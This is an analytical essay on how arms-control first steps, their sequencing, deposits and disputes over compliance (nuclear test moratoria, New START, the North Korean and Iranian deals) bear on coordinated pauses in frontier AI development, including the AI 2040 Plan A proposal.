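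Neither side had a right to inspect the other, so each relied on its own seismometers and air samples. Schelling thought both had probably kept the moratorium, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. His exception was a good guess, because in 1960 and 1961 the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government did not count as weapons tests.

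The commitments loosened over time. In December 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. Dozens of tests followed that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

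A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The moratorium had held for almost three years, and the Soviet Union gained several months by preparing for its end.

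President Kennedy tried again in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, saying that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and the two governments agreed on a "hotline" within ten days of the speech. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. Neither side was giving up much at first, because both had finished their latest series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962 and missiles were already replacing bombers.

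The exchange had slowed by the autumn. Clinton St. Quarterly relies on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who thought it had worked so well that it made Washington uncomfortable. The Soviets began to propose steps of their own, and the Americans had to match them or sour the improved atmosphere. West Germany increasingly objected, and an election was approaching. Etzioni's account suggests that a government planning a first step should decide in advance how far it is willing to go if the other side accepts.

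There is little evidence that Kennedy knowingly used GRIT, although Bidgood credits him with using it. She found a copy of Osgood's book, sent by someone in Ann Arbor, listed in Kennedy's papers. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The episode is better evidence for Osgood's prediction about how an opponent may respond than for the claim that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan.

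### The Soviet test halt of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev persisted for much longer and got less in return. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would continue the halt if the United States stopped testing too. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished an active round of testing, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and modern, and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test.

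Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' test sites. That July American scientists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within range of the main Soviet site, and two more stations followed. The scientists wanted to learn how well the local rock carried vibrations and how much background noise there was, because both affect how small an explosion a seismometer can detect.

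Remarkably, the Soviet government let foreigners put instruments close to a secret site. But the stations addressed only the American objection about monitoring, and could not persuade officials who wanted to keep testing for other reasons. The House of Representatives was more receptive and voted in August 1986 to stop most tests for a year, but it dropped the measure in October, before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik.

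The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt. In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February after a pause of more than eighteen months.

Gorbachev got some progress on nuclear testing, though not the matching moratorium he had asked for. Formal talks began in November 1987. In 1988 each government let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and in 1990 they ratified long-delayed treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. It is hard to say how much of this came from the moratorium, because relations between the two countries were improving for many other reasons.

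### The presidential initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later Gorbachev made broadly the same promises and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises.

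Some of these measures were permanent cuts. Others were suspensions that could be reversed, since ships could take weapons back on board and bombers could return to alert. The two governments signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections. They withdrew thousands of weapons within about a year, far faster than a treaty could have entered into force. American officials later said that Russia had not finished eliminating its ground forces' warheads. Without inspections, they could not prove this, and Russia had no agreed way to disprove it.

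Conditions were unusually good for a matching step. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments anxious about who controlled thousands of small, portable warheads. With Germany reunited, American nuclear artillery shells that could only have hit Germany or its neighbours had lost most of their purpose. Bush would have had good reasons to withdraw the weapons even if Gorbachev had done nothing. Bidgood counts Bush's initiatives as another success for GRIT, and they fit its rules on announcing a step and inviting a response. But they were much larger than the small first steps Osgood proposed, and Bush could act on that scale because he was mostly giving up weapons he no longer wanted.

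### Missiles and warheads since 2019

The next case arose from a dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile and withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Russia denied the charge. President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and he asked NATO countries to make a similar promise.

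NATO called the offer not credible because, in its view, Russia had already deployed the 9M729. If that was true, Russia was asking NATO to forgo missiles that Russia already had. In October 2020 Putin went further, offering to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps. He also proposed mutual inspections, in which NATO could inspect the missiles in Kaliningrad and Russia could inspect American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers it suspected could also fire cruise missiles. NATO still objected that Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

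The inspections might have shown what was in Kaliningrad on the day of a visit, but they would not have settled the two sides' years-long argument over the missile's range or found launchers elsewhere in Russia. Because NATO refused them, though, it never learned what Russia would have shown. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said the country no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing American launchers in the Philippines and elsewhere and plans to station missiles in Germany. By then Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a Ukrainian city.

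Seven weeks later Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the limits in New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, for one year after it was due to expire on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Newsmax's *Russia: Awaiting US Response on Expiring Nuclear Treaty* (2026). It could not be extended again, because it permitted only one extension and the two governments had used that in 2021.

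Verification would have been weak because the 2025 offer did not bring inspectors back. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to Republic World's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Continue Nuclear Limits After New Start Expiry* (2026), Putin had said he could not allow American inspections while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

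President Trump said in October 2025 that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but by mid-January he had sent no formal answer. "If it expires, it expires," he told the *New York Times*, and said he wanted a more ambitious treaty that included China. He turned Putin down on the day New START ended. The Independent's *Trump rejects Putin's offer to extend New START nuclear treaty* quotes his statement that the old treaty was badly negotiated and "being grossly violated", and that experts should work on a modernised one. China, which has about 600 warheads compared with roughly 4,000 each for Russia and the United States, declined to take part.

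The two sides may have had a smaller understanding. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. "Nothing drastic" does not specify which deployments would break the deal. If the six months began in February, they ended in August.

At the G7 summit in June, Trump again called for a nuclear deal with Russia and China (Burkov, 2026, *Трамп хочет сделки по ядерному разоружению с Россией и Китаем*). In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States for the end of New START, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the envoy was giving his government's side. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would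 take a long time. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, notes that no treaty then limited Russian or American nuclear weapons.

### What went with matching

The table treats the two attempts of 1958 as separate cases, because they had opposite results.

| First step or offer | Asked in return | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
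| Soviet Union stops all tests, March 1958 | US and Britain stop too | Each side's own instruments | No match; Soviet tests resume in September |
| US and Britain offer a halt from 31 October 1958 | Soviet Union stops too | Each side's own instruments | Matched after two late Soviet tests; Soviet Union resumes in September 1961 |
| US forgoes atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Others do the same | Each side's own instruments | Matched; treaty in August |
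| Soviet Union stops all tests, August 1985 | US stops too | Own instruments; private American seismic stations from 1986 | No match; Soviet tests resume in February 1987 |
| US withdraws short-range weapons, September 1991 | Similar Soviet steps | No agreed inspection | Matched in eight days; later doubts about Russian performance |
| Russia forgoes intermediate-range missiles, 2019 | US and NATO do the same | Mutual inspection offered in 2020 | No match; Russia ends it in August 2025 |
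| Russia offers to keep New START limits, September 2025 | US keeps them too | No inspection | US rejects it in February 2026 |

The first mover's timing seems to matter a great deal. In March 1958 and in 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing just after completing its own tests, when the Americans had more planned. In 2019, NATO believed that Russia already had the missile it was proposing to forgo. Each time, the other side thought it would give up more by matching the step than the first mover had given up by taking it. The burden was more even when the other side did match. By 31 October 1958 both sides had hurried through their tests, in 1963 both had finished a series, and in 1991 both wanted the weapons under tighter control. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators also involved a similar burden for both companies.

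The three matched steps came with no offer of inspection, while the Soviet test halt of 1985 and the Russian missile moratorium, which were not matched, both came with some access for outsiders. Governments tend to offer inspection when the other side has already refused, so it appears most often in the hardest cases, and this pattern does not show that it is useless. Agreement is also easier without inspection when each side can watch the other from a distance, as with large nuclear tests, or would have taken the step anyway.

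Moscow matched all three of the American steps and offers in the table, while Washington matched none of the four Soviet or Russian ones. Perhaps the weaker side tends to match the stronger side's restraint because it gains more from a shared limit. The United States was well ahead in long-range missiles in 1963, and the Soviet Union was falling apart in 1991. That explanation would encourage Americans who want to pause AI first, since their companies lead China's. But the Soviet and Russian offers were also the badly timed ones, so these cases cannot show whether strength or timing mattered.

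Seven cases are too few to estimate how often a first step works. They all involve the same two powers and the same kind of weapon, and some are episodes in a single dispute. Historians remember them because they were dramatic, while offers that an opponent ignored have mostly been forgotten. Supporters of GRIT tend to cite Kennedy in 1963 and Bush in 1991, which both worked, but selecting only failures would make the strategy look hopeless.

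The count also depends on how long one is willing to wait. Gorbachev's second halt to testing, in October 1991, brought no immediate American halt. Congress imposed one by law the following autumn, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since September 1992. Someone following Osgood's advice to persist could call that a success, though it came a year after the second Soviet halt and seven years after the first. A frontier developer with a lead of months could not wait that long.

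## In what order the steps are taken

Bush and Gorbachev acted before the other side had promised anything. Two sides that are already negotiating can agree in advance on the order of their steps, which determines how much each would lose if the other stopped halfway.

### Four orders

The simplest order is for both sides to act at once, as when two countries exchange prisoners by walking them across a bridge from opposite ends. Alder and Birch could both stop their large runs at noon on 1 January. This works best for steps that are quick and easy to see. A pause in training has to last for months, so a simultaneous start protects each side only on the first day. Many return steps, such as building a power station, are also slow, though a government can suspend a tariff overnight.

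With alternating steps, the parties agree beforehand what each will do and then take turns, so each can look at the other's last step before taking its next one. Osgood's initiatives also alternate, but he left the other side to choose its response.

With instalments against confirmed steps, one side pays a part each time an inspector confirms a piece of the other side's work. People often pay builders this way, with one sum when the foundations are in and another when the roof is on. The inspector's report triggers the payment, so the payer has less room to invent reasons for delay.

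The last option is a deposit held by a third party. Iran and the United States used one in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money left the account only after Algeria had certified that the 52 hostages were out of Iran, so neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow. In that case the deposit was the concession itself, but it can also be a separate sum that a party loses if it breaks its promise, as with a tenant's deposit.

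### Why the second mover is tempted

The weakness of alternating steps is that the side that moves second already has what it wanted when its turn comes. Suppose Alder and Birch each have to make a concession that costs the company making it 60 and is worth 100 to the other. If both perform, each gains 40.

Suppose Alder goes first and gives up its 60. Birch now has 100. It keeps 40 if it performs and all 100 if it defaults, but defaulting leaves Alder 60 worse off than if Alder had never started. Alder can foresee this, so it declines to go first. Birch declines for the same reason, and they lose a deal that would have been worth 40 to each.

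They could instead divide the exchange into ten equal rounds, in which each step costs the side taking it 6 and is worth 10 to the other. If Birch defaults in the first round, it saves 6 but gives up a net gain of 4 in each of the nine remaining rounds, a total of 36. Alder is never more than one step ahead of Birch, so it can lose at most 6.

The last round is still a problem. Once Alder has taken its tenth step, Birch has nothing more to gain from the deal and can save 6 by not responding, ending with 46 instead of 40. Alder foresees this and withholds its tenth step, which makes the ninth round the last. As with a pause that has a known end date, the same reasoning can then eliminate each remaining round, back to the first.

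A deposit fixes this. Suppose Birch gives a bank slightly more than 6, which it gets back after the tenth round and loses if it defaults. Birch would then lose more by defaulting in the last round than it would save, so it keeps its side of the agreement, Alder can safely take its tenth step, and the unravelling never starts. The same deposit covers every earlier round, because a default at any point would end the exchange.

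| | One exchange | Ten equal rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each step | 60 | 6 |
| Most that Alder can lose | 60 | 6 |
| What Birch saves by defaulting on a step | 60 | 6 |
| Deposit needed from Birch | Just above 60 | Just above 6 |

The rounds don't have to be equal. If the last step cost Birch only 1, a deposit just above 1 would cover it. The step before it could cost about 1.67, because by defaulting there Birch would lose both the deposit and its gain of 0.67 from the last round. So the deposit can be smallest when the large steps come early and the small ones late. Osgood recommended starting with small steps, but he was advising governments that had no agreement or deposit and didn't yet know whether the other side would respond.

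All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether a party has defaulted. The bank has to know whether to return Birch's money. If its inspector catches only half of all defaults, the deposit must be above 12, and if the inspector sometimes accuses an honest company, a larger deposit makes honest companies less willing to sign. Dividing the exchange also requires somebody to judge twenty steps instead of two, and the parties can dispute any of them. Some concessions cannot be divided, such as a nuclear reactor, which generates no electricity when only a tenth of it has been built.

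### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its nuclear plants within a month and let the IAEA monitor the freeze, mainly in return for new reactors. The plants included a small working reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, two larger reactors under construction, and a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

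In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. The reactors would have a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. Until then, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year.

So the United States got its freeze before the end of 1994, while the new reactors, its main obligation in return, were nine years away. The negotiators put another exchange in between. After the consortium had finished a significant part of the project, but before it delivered the key nuclear components, North Korea would have to satisfy the IAEA about how much plutonium it had made. North Korea would finish dismantling the frozen plants when the new reactors were complete.

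The project fell behind almost immediately. The supply contract took fourteen months instead of about six, and the builders didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Some of the oil also arrived late. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb.

By 2002 the two governments also disagreed about which side had to act next. The IAEA expected its investigation of past plutonium production to take three or four years, so Washington wanted North Korea to start cooperating at once. North Korea replied that its cooperation was not yet due, because the consortium was nowhere near ready to deliver the components. The Framework tied that cooperation to the progress of construction and gave no date, so a delay in one side's step also delayed the other's.

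In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and in November the consortium decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then separated plutonium from some 8,000 fuel rods stored at Yongbyon since 1994. The consortium gave up on the reactors in May 2006, when they were about a third built, and North Korea tested a bomb that October.

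Freezing its plants first was less dangerous for North Korea than it looks, because it kept the plants and the fuel rods on its own territory and could restart within weeks if the promised reactors never came. For about $400 million, spent mostly on oil, the United States got eight years in which Yongbyon produced no plutonium. That was probably a good bargain, but North Korea could quickly end the freeze.

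### "Action for action", 2007 and 2008

The next attempt used shorter steps. In September 2005 the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia agreed to proceed on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". In February 2007 they agreed on the first exchange, in which North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon within 60 days and readmit inspectors, and the others would send 50,000 tons of fuel oil.

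The reactor was still running when the deadline passed in April. North Korea was waiting for the release of about $25 million, which had been frozen in a Macau bank after the US Treasury accused the bank of laundering money. The United States had promised to resolve the matter, but the February agreement did not mention it. North Korea got the money in June and shut the reactor down in July.

Under a second agreement, in October 2007, North Korea would by 31 December disable its three main plants at Yongbyon, so that restarting them would take many months, and give a complete declaration of its nuclear programmes. The other parties would provide energy aid worth another 950,000 tons of oil. The United States would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in parallel with North Korea's actions, but the agreement gave no date for this.

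In January 2008 North Korea slowed the disabling work and complained that the aid was late. It handed over its declaration on 26 June, almost six months late. President Bush told Congress the same day that he intended to take North Korea off the list, which he could do after 45 days. The next day North Korea blew up Yongbyon's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

The 45 days ended in August, and North Korea was still on the list. Before removing it, the United States wanted a protocol for checking the declaration, with rights to take samples and visit undeclared sites. The October agreement had not required such a protocol for removal. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had said in June that Washington was moving verification forward from a later phase.

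Washington's motive was reasonable, because a declaration that nobody could check was worth little, and removing North Korea from the list would use up one of the main rewards Washington had left. But Washington asked for more in return for its response after North Korea had already handed over the declaration. North Korea stopped the disabling work in August and began to restore the plants in September.

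On 11 October 2008 the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in exchange for assurances on verification, some only verbal. In December North Korea refused to agree in writing to sampling, the talks failed, and the United States said oil shipments would stop. About three-quarters of the promised aid had arrived by then. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested another nuclear bomb in May.

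The short steps limited the losses, since neither government had a nine-year obligation outstanding when the deal collapsed. But the deal tied a concrete reward to a document whose completeness nobody could judge, and each government could say that it had moved first and was still waiting for the other.

### Iran's instalments in 2014

The governments that negotiated with Iran in 2013 chose steps that were easier to count. Sanctions had trapped roughly $100 billion of Iran's money in foreign banks. Under the Joint Plan of Action, the governments agreed to release $4.2 billion of it in eight instalments while Iran kept to its six-month nuclear freeze.

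The deal with Iran took effect on 20 January 2014. The IAEA reported that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5%, and the United States and the European Union suspended some of their sanctions within hours. Inspectors then had daily access to the two main enrichment plants, and the IAEA reported on Iran's progress every month.

Iran received six of the instalments, of $550 million each, on scheduled dates from 1 February to 20 July, the final day of the six months. The other two, of $450 million each, depended on its progress in diluting uranium. Iran had about 209 kilograms enriched to nearly 20%, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. It had promised to dilute half of this and convert the rest to an oxide. It received one payment when the IAEA confirmed that the dilution was half done, and the other in April, when the IAEA confirmed that it was finished.

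This was close to the ten-round exchange between Alder and Birch. If Iran had defaulted just after a payment, it would have gained at most about $550 million it had not earned and lost the remaining instalments. July might have been the dangerous last round, but both sides were hoping for a larger deal. They extended the arrangement to November 2014, with a further $2.8 billion in instalments, and then to June 2015 at $700 million a month. The permanent deal, which included a snapback for United Nations sanctions, followed two weeks later, in July 2015.

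Instalments worked partly because the quantities could be measured. An inspector can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, and a bank can confirm a transfer. The stakes were also modest, since most of Iran's money stayed frozen and Iran kept its centrifuges. The nuclear analyst David Albright estimated that eliminating the 20% stock would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb from 1–1.6 months to 1.9–2.2 months. The harder concessions were left to the 2015 deal, so the 2014 instalments are weaker evidence of how well the method works when the stakes are high.

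### Pairing steps that differ in reversibility

Dividing a deal into small steps helps much less if one side can undo its steps and the other can't. Suppose Alder pays Birch in cash over the ten rounds, and Birch switches off another tenth of its chips in each round. After the tenth round, Birch has all the cash and can switch every chip back on. If that recovers the full cost of its concession, defaulting saves it 60 rather than 6. The deposit then has to be above 60 again and has to stay with the bank for as long as Alder wants the chips idle.

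One answer is to exchange continuing benefits for continuing restraint, and to save permanent benefits for permanent steps. The Iran deal roughly did this. Iran received the $550 million instalments for extending the freeze by another few weeks, and the $450 million ones for diluting uranium, which it could reverse only by enriching the uranium again. The Agreed Framework also paired its steps sensibly on paper, with yearly oil for the freeze and finished reactors for dismantled plants, but the exchange of reactors for dismantling was so far in the future that neither side ever reached it.

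It is also hard to know in advance how reversible a step is. North Korea restarted the Yongbyon reactor in 2013 with a different cooling system, even though the demolition of its cooling tower had looked permanent. Taking a country off a terrorism list looks easy to reverse, but the United States had to wait nine years for the right political moment to put North Korea back on its list in 2017.

AI development has the same problem. A company that pauses training can restart within days, but it may not be able to undo the effects of the pause. If a leading company stops for six months while its rival continues, it can't get that time back. Published research also stays public whatever happens to the deal.

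### The order of steps in Plan A

The most detailed proposed sequence for AI is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments ought to do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Two summaries, *A short summary of AI 2040* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the second by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, give the main steps in roughly this order:

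1. The United States and China declare where their compute is.
2. The whole world stops new training runs, while companies keep serving customers with existing models.
3. The governments negotiate lasting rules and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. In the early 2030s training speeds up again under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish their algorithms and training methods. Both countries raise a ceiling on how capable models may be, at the same time and by the same amount.
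5. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at about the level of the best human experts, and use those models for safety research.
6. If the safety problems are solved, which the scenario puts around 2040, development continues to superintelligence.

The two countries take most of these steps simultaneously, so neither has to wait long for the other's response. Under the moving ceiling, each increase is small and both countries receive it at the same time, so neither has to go second.

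The early stages are riskier because the pause comes before the lasting rules. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence by an employee of METR, which evaluates frontier models, describes the start as a rushed "crude stopgap deal". Astral Codex Ten reported in July that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If the two governments made a deal sooner, they would have to begin with weaker checks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also starts in stages.

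Transparency is the hardest step to pair with another because, even if both countries publish, the leader has more to reveal. Planned Obsolescence supports transparency but points out that the United States would have to give up "a huge chunk" of its lead over China, and its companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets. If China left the deal a year later, it would keep everything it had learned. The AI Futures Project deliberately accepts some of these losses because it wants companies in several countries to catch up, so that no single government or company controls the technology.

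The plan also has each country put its new data centres at risk, somewhat like a deposit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down, because otherwise the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much compute. In the scenario, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each country would destroy its own machines before letting the other capture them.

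Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* shows why the deposit matters. It expects compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the compute makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. By its calculation, self-improvement would run 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A year of progress would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Destroying the new data centres would remove most of the extra compute, but governments would still have the published techniques they had judged too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the deal could start using them immediately.

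This deposit also can only be lost all at once. A deposit of slightly more than 6 was enough to protect ten small rounds, but no government would wreck a large part of its rival's economy, and its own, over a minor breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related objection that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. It cites a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree.

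One of the people who wrote the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought that even a loose arrangement, with open research and the threat of destruction, would be better than an unregulated race. The essayist answered that radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous turn in AI research might be visible only to experts who disagree with each other. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact, much as Allied staffs were in the Second World War. That would help with small disputes, but the wartime allies had a common enemy and a clear measure of success. Negotiators were also in frequent contact with North Korea in 2008, but they still couldn't tell whether its declaration was complete.

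In August Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because a working American system would make a deal easier to reach. In July the AI Futures Project had suggested that the United States could set a limit on risk that it could meet without China's help, then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up.

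That would have the United States move first in an alternating exchange, but with a step it could reverse. A limit on risk would work well as that step. The group's proposal that companies publish the code and results of their safety research would work less well, because Washington could not undo publication if China failed to respond.

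## Why parties disagree about performance

When the Yongbyon deal collapsed in 2008, the United States and North Korea each thought the other had broken it. Such disputes have several sources. The text may be unclear about what has to stop, or it may leave out an important point that the negotiators discussed. One side may have promised something that only a bank, a parliament or an ally can deliver. A party may stop performing because of a hostile act that the agreement doesn't mention. A party that regrets the deal also has a reason to accuse the other side of a breach.

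Disputes over Iran's nuclear programme since 2003 include examples of all of these causes of disagreement. A short-lived 2012 deal with North Korea is the clearest example of a disagreement over a point that was never written down.

### Unclear scope: Iran from 2003 to 2005

To enrich uranium, a country first converts ore concentrate into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. It then spins the gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. A promise to suspend enrichment might cover only the spinning, or also the workshops that make centrifuges and the plant that makes the gas.

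In Tehran on 21 October 2003, Iran told the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would voluntarily suspend its enrichment activities, and left the IAEA to define which activities that covered. The ministers said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology once it had resolved their concerns. In November Iran told the IAEA that it would stop work at its Natanz plant and would not produce feed material for enrichment. Its workshops kept making centrifuge parts, which were not on the list of suspended activities that Iran gave the agency in December.

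The governments tried to close this gap in Brussels in February 2004. Iran agreed to stop assembling and testing centrifuges, and to stop making parts as far as its existing contracts allowed. It understood that the Europeans would in return help close its case at the IAEA's governing board in June. But some private workshops kept making parts, which Iran blamed on contract disputes. Iran also prepared to produce uranium hexafluoride at its conversion plant in Isfahan. When the IAEA objected, Iran answered that its suspension had never covered conversion, which seems inconsistent with what it had told the agency in November.

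In June the board criticised Iran in a resolution that the three European governments had drafted, and Iran went back to making and assembling centrifuges. MEMRI, an American group hostile to the Iranian government, blames the resolution on Iranian violations, but also records Iran's reply that it had promised only a temporary suspension and that Europe had not kept its side of the agreement. Both complaints had merit. Some of Iran's workshops had kept working, though nobody could prove that its contracts allowed it to stop more of them. The Europeans had probably promised only to try to close the case, but in June they led the criticism instead.

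The agreement the four governments reached in Paris on 15 November 2004 was far more precise. Its text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004*, lists the manufacture and import of centrifuges and their components, the assembly, installation, testing and operation of centrifuges, all plutonium separation, and "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation". Even so, the deal nearly collapsed later that month when Iran asked to exempt 20 centrifuges for research, according to the Iranian state news agency IRNA (2004). Iran dropped the request after the IAEA agreed to watch the machines with cameras instead of sealing them. Kerr's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* reports that the IAEA's head confirmed the suspension on 25 November. The IAEA's board then decided, despite American pressure, not to refer Iran's past violations to the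 UN Security Council.

The list mostly ended the argument over parts and conversion, and Iran and the Europeans began to argue about what the suspension was for. It was to last while they negotiated a long-term agreement containing "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was peaceful. Iran thought close inspection of its enrichment would be enough, while the Europeans thought Iran had to give up enrichment entirely. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the Paris text also left open whether to judge Iran by its recent cooperation or by its record of breaking its safeguards obligations.

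By the summer of 2005 Iran was accusing the Europeans of dragging out the talks to make a temporary suspension permanent. On 1 August it told the IAEA that it would restart conversion. On 5 August the Europeans presented their offer, which included nuclear fuel supplies and economic cooperation but required Iran to make a binding commitment to give up enrichment and conversion. In their summary, reproduced in the IAEA's *E3/EU Proposals for a Long-Term Agreement* (2005), the Europeans quoted the Paris Agreement and added a reminder in brackets that the suspension covered conversion. Iran called the offer insulting and restarted the Isfahan plant on 8 August.

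The Paris text supports the Europeans because the suspension covered conversion by name and the talks were still under way. The Europeans had also taken the smaller steps they had promised, such as resuming trade talks. But Iran had never agreed to give up enrichment for good. Under the text, the suspension was voluntary and "not a legal obligation", and the Europeans had no deadline for making an offer. Iran did not lose much by waiting. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator at the time, later said it had got the Isfahan plant working during the talks.

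### An understanding left out of the text: the Leap Day deal

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced, in separate statements, what they had agreed in Beijing the week before. In both, North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and let the IAEA monitor the halt to enrichment, while the United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. North Korea's statement added that its moratorium would last while the talks remained productive.

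Sixteen days later North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite in April, for the hundredth anniversary of its founder Kim Il Sung's birth. American officials said they had warned in Beijing that launching one would break the deal, because a rocket that can reach orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. North Korea said it had maintained throughout the talks that the moratorium did not cover satellites. It also pointed out that the agreed words were "long-range missile launch", with no mention of ballistic missile technology in general.

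The United States suspended the food aid before the launch. The rocket took off on 13 April and soon broke apart. Four days later North Korea said it was no longer bound by the deal, and neither the food nor the inspectors ever reached the country.

North Korea's case is reasonable on the wording alone. The American reading has better support in a 2009 Security Council resolution that banned North Korea from any launch using ballistic missile technology. But North Korea had rejected that resolution, so the Americans had little reason to think that North Korea meant the same thing by "missile" as the Council did. If both accounts of the talks are accurate, the two sides announced a deal knowing that they disagreed about satellites.

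Negotiators sometimes leave a disagreement unresolved on purpose because they couldn't reach an agreement if they had to settle it first. If Alder and Birch can't agree on whether reinforcement learning counts as training but sign a ban on "training" anyway, they will have the same argument again after Alder has idled its chips.

### Return steps that depend on others: the 2015 deal after 2018

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, which replaced the interim deal of 2013, Iran agreed to enrich uranium no further than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, and to accept extensive inspections. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. Under paragraph 26, the US Administration would refrain from re-imposing the sanctions it had lifted, with the same reservation about the role of Congress as in 2013. The same paragraph records Iran's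 statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part".

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. He objected mainly to the deal itself, which he thought rested on a false belief that Iran's intentions were peaceful and did nothing about its missiles or its support for armed groups. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept within the nuclear limits.

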